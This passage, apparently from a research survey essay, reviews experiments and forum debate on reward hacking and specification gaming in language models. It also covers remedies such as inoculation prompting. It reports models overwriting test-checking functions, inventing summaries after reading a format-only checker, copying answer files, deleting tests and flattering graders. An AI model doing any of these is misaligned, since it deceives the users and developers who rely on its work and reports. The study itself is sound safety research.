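2. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones. A language model judged which answers were honest, and the researchers also checked the data by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 answers.
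3. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on the honest answers.
4. They tested the trained model on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same honest answers made the model cheat less.

The reasoning before each answer probably explains this. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. In the example with 10, 20 and 0, the model considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, but then wrote a correct program. Training on that text taught the model to consider such tricks even when nobody had suggested them, and sometimes it used them.

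The researchers also considered "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data that another copy of the same model wrote. If this were the whole explanation, one model's data should not affect a different model. But GPT-4o cheated more after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. Every model still cheated more when trained without the instruction than with it, so the effect was not purely subliminal.

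The labels in this experiment were perfect only for judging the final answers. Turner observed in the comments that the training had often reinforced the right choice for the wrong reasons. Shah considered a stricter standard for the pull-request quiz, under which good feedback rewards good outputs only when the reasons are good. The feedback in this experiment was faulty by that standard. The experiment shows that checking outcomes perfectly is not enough to prevent task gaming. It used supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, not reinforcement learning, and the researchers think this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why leading models cheat today.

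The other experiment trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of these fictional documents. One set said that Anthropic's model Claude always hacks its reward when it can, and the other said that it never does. The researchers then trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other and gave them tasks designed to elicit cheating.

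| Share of responses that hacked the task | Before the documents | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The models apparently learned a description of how Claude behaves and acted on it. Extreme cheating also rose but stayed rare. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, Haiku models trained on the "always hacks" documents tried to overwrite the function that tested their code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for models trained on neither set of documents. Only the models trained on the "always hacks" documents succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

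These effects are small and took a lot of text to produce. The "always hacks" set alone had about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and one of the models did not hack more after training on it. Some criteria for hacking were also loose, such as whether a description of a painting used pretentious language. More realistic training afterwards brought the overwriting of tests back to zero or nearly zero, though slight increases in milder hacking remained. Still, hacking increased after training on text about it, without any reward for hacking.

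*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that it is unhelpfully broad to say that every kind of training, even predicting text in documents, has an implicit reward, and that the resulting bad behaviour exploits it. If any training that leads to bad behaviour has a misspecified reward by definition, developers learn nothing about what to change from finding that the reward was misspecified.

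### Before and after reasoning training

Both experiments set out to make models cheat. To find out what ordinary training does, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested finished models on tasks that leave room for cheating. In their definition, an action games the specification if it meets two conditions: the model's developers or users did not intend it, and it scores highly according to an evaluation function. The definition does not mention training. The researchers built eight settings, counting the easy and hard coding problems separately:

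| Setting | What counts as gaming |
| --- | --- |
| Customer service | Giving angry customers the link for rating the model less often than friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding problems, easy and hard | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
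| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice with a rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action because it brings high reward |

In some settings, a single response isn't enough to show gaming, so the researchers compared rates. If a model left out the rating link for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming score would be 20%. The email setting similarly has a control version, in which the email recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant, a change that wouldn't affect the model.

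The leading models in the study included xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. All the models gamed their task descriptions at least some of the time in most settings, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least. In one run of the data-entry task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file meant to contain an article for it to summarize was empty. It read the program that would check its work, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

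Newer models still cheat. Rogero reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In another study, an auditor model attributed 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on a set of programming tasks to retrieving a known solution.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the developer had made one model from the other with training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. The later model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would take a rate of 10% to 27%. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, perhaps because the earlier OLMo model had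 already learned from the outputs of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

More reasoning at test time had a weaker effect. All six models whose reasoning length could be adjusted gamed their tasks more often when they reasoned for longer, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed tasks at least as often with no reasoning at all.

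### Why the rises do not show that the rewards were flawed

Reasoning training may have rewarded these models for cheating. METR drew a similar inference about the models it tested. It noted that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, but took the cheating as evidence that they had learned to cheat for reward in training. A reply in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking* called this plausible but not fully substantiated, because rewards that don't favor cheating might still teach persistence that later leads to it.

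Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training reinforced and how much from the general style of reasoning that training imparts. They had no access to the leading models' training environments or to records of their behavior in them. The gap between coding and other settings is consistent with both explanations. Many of the training environments involved coding, so the models may have hacked similar tests there and earned reward for it. They may equally have learned honest ways of reasoning about code that lead to cheating when a test is wrong.

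Part of the rise may be due to greater competence. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in complicated settings such as data entry, so they couldn't cheat there. Data entry is one of the three coding settings, so this could account for some of the 301%. The later models also more often mentioned opportunities to cheat, although the earlier ones may have noticed these opportunities without writing them down.

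A comparison by Thaman has the same limitation. On tasks that require several steps with tools, DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and initial training, and R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning alone. Thaman points out that all of the later training differs between the models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Even if it did, it would show that reinforcement learning increases cheating, not that the rewards were wrong.

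Better evidence comes from developers, who can examine what their rewards reinforced. Anthropic did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote special cases to pass tests, and attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. That supports METR's inference for one behavior in one model, but the other models and behaviors would need similar evidence.

### Is it specification gaming at all?

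In spring 2025, many people complained that OpenAI's o3 lied and cheated, and called this reward hacking. Steven Byrnes objected to this use of the term in *steve2152's Shortform*. He defined reward hacking, or specification gaming, as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want. But the complaints were about o3 in ordinary use, where it gets no reward.

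Byrnes saw two possible explanations for o3's lying and cheating. OpenAI might have rewarded this behaviour in training, which would be reward hacking. Or the training process might have made cheating impossible but pushed o3 towards "ruthless consequentialism", a readiness to do whatever gets a result, which then led it to cheat after deployment. The behaviour is equally bad either way, but only in the first case did training reward cheating.

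The label mattered to Byrnes partly because he took saying that o3 gamed its specification to mean blaming the reward that trained it. About a month earlier, he had noticed that what he called "outer misalignment" was more or less synonymous with "specification gaming".

Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed to Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the idea that o3 cheats *because* it hacked rewards in training. He still thought it would be wrong for a customer to say that o3 "reward-hacked" by editing the tests for a program.

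Rauno Arike suggested using "reward hacking" only for gaming rewards in reinforcement learning, and "specification gaming" for any case where a model satisfies an objective literally but not as intended, whether the objective comes from a reward or a prompt. This fits the wording of the 2020 definition, which doesn't restrict where the specification comes from.

Byrnes replied with a test case. A customer called Harry writes, "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." The model deletes the tests and leaves the code broken. It hasn't done what Harry literally asked, so it can't have gamed his request. Arike agreed and called this a plain failure to follow instructions. If Harry had asked the model to rewrite the code and get all the tests to pass, deleting the tests would be specification gaming. If he had asked for that and added "Don't cheat", Arike thought whether it was specification gaming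 would depend on what the phrase implicitly rules out.

Nishimura-Gasparian, who posts on the forum as Kei, defended the broader usage, and thought it useful to have a term for undesired behaviour that scores well on an evaluation, whether or not it occurs in reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already used "reward hacking" for their models' behaviour in evaluations. The narrower usage also makes the label depend on the model's training history, which outsiders can't see. Suppose a model writes the expected answers to a test straight into its program. On Byrnes's definition, an evaluator can't say whether this is specification gaming without knowing whether the developer ever used such a test as a reward, although the behaviour is the same either way.

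Byrnes answered that in the older examples, some objective always gave the behaviour a high score, as the game did for the boat. It is hard to find such an objective when o3 deletes a test for a customer, because the customer will not rate the result highly and deleting tests does not count as debugging.

Each side has a point about different cases. In METR's tests and the eight settings, a program or a stated rule scores the behaviour, so an observer can identify gaming without knowing anything about the model's training. An ordinary request may have no such score, in which case "cheating" or "ignoring instructions" is often more accurate than "gaming".

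Byrnes also denied that sycophancy is reward hacking if the average user likes it, even when it comes from training on users' ratings. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* does count sycophancy, because it defines reward hacking by the developer's intent. A flattering model is exploiting its reward if the developers wanted honest answers, but if they wanted to please users, it is doing what they meant to reward.

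### When reward becomes the task

The distinction between exploitation and task gaming becomes less clear if a model tries to work out what its grader wants and treats pleasing the grader as its task. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses the term "reward seeker" for a model that cares about reward for its own sake, and says its author knew of no observed case.

Later evidence makes this less clear. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of a model on fictional documents. The first copy's documents said that graders reward a certain code style, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy used it 70%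 of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. In a separate example, a late checkpoint had to produce a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The checkpoint answered 4. This answer breaks the user's instruction but satisfies the apparent grader, so whether it counts as specification gaming depends on whether the instruction or the grader defines the specification.

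Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else, so their results don't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. They add that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without thinking about reward, and a reward seeker can behave well when it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

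### Remedies for different causes

If a faulty reward taught a model to cheat, the obvious remedy is to correct the reward. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* quotes Sara Price of Anthropic as saying that the company's main defence has been to strengthen its training environments so that models can't hack them. Strengthening tests also reduces cheating. One of Thaman's tasks asked for certain records from a large log file, which took about eight steps to do honestly. In one run, o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 did the task properly. Across the benchmark, such changes cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. But each change removes a particular opportunity to cheat, and the model may still cheat when it finds another.

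The experiment with honest answers suggests that correcting rewards may also not be enough. Developers can instead try to change what a model learns from the same rewards. With *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. A model that then hacks is following instructions, so the training does not teach it to defy them. Rogero reports that this has worked better than some alternatives, but it has known gaps and nobody understands well why it works. In *recontextualization*, as Azarbal describes it, developers generate answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then train the model on those answers with more permissive prompts. The experiment with honest answers did the reverse, generating answers with a prompt that encouraged cheating and then training the model on them with a neutral one.

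A third approach is to change the model's dispositions, for example by making it readier to admit that it can't do a task. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* recommends this for task gaming that does not come from a faulty reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried something similar by changing only the prompt, telling models to skip a task they couldn't solve. In the data-entry setting, the rate of invented answers fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The same kind of option helped less with coding problems, and overall it reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but not by the others.

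They also told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. This almost eliminated invalid sales but had much less effect on the coding problems. A developer would rarely know which exploit to forbid, and general requests can fail. In METR's tests on one task, the model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when asked to use methods that the task's designer probably intended.

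Training might change dispositions more deeply than a prompt can. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. The test concerned misconduct such as blackmail, so it is only indirect evidence about cheating on tasks. A comment on *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* proposes the more direct target of getting a model that knows it is hacking to stop, without relying on a signal that detects the hacks.

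Developers can combine remedies. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was fixing or removing environments that encourage misaligned behaviour and also expanding its alignment training. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.
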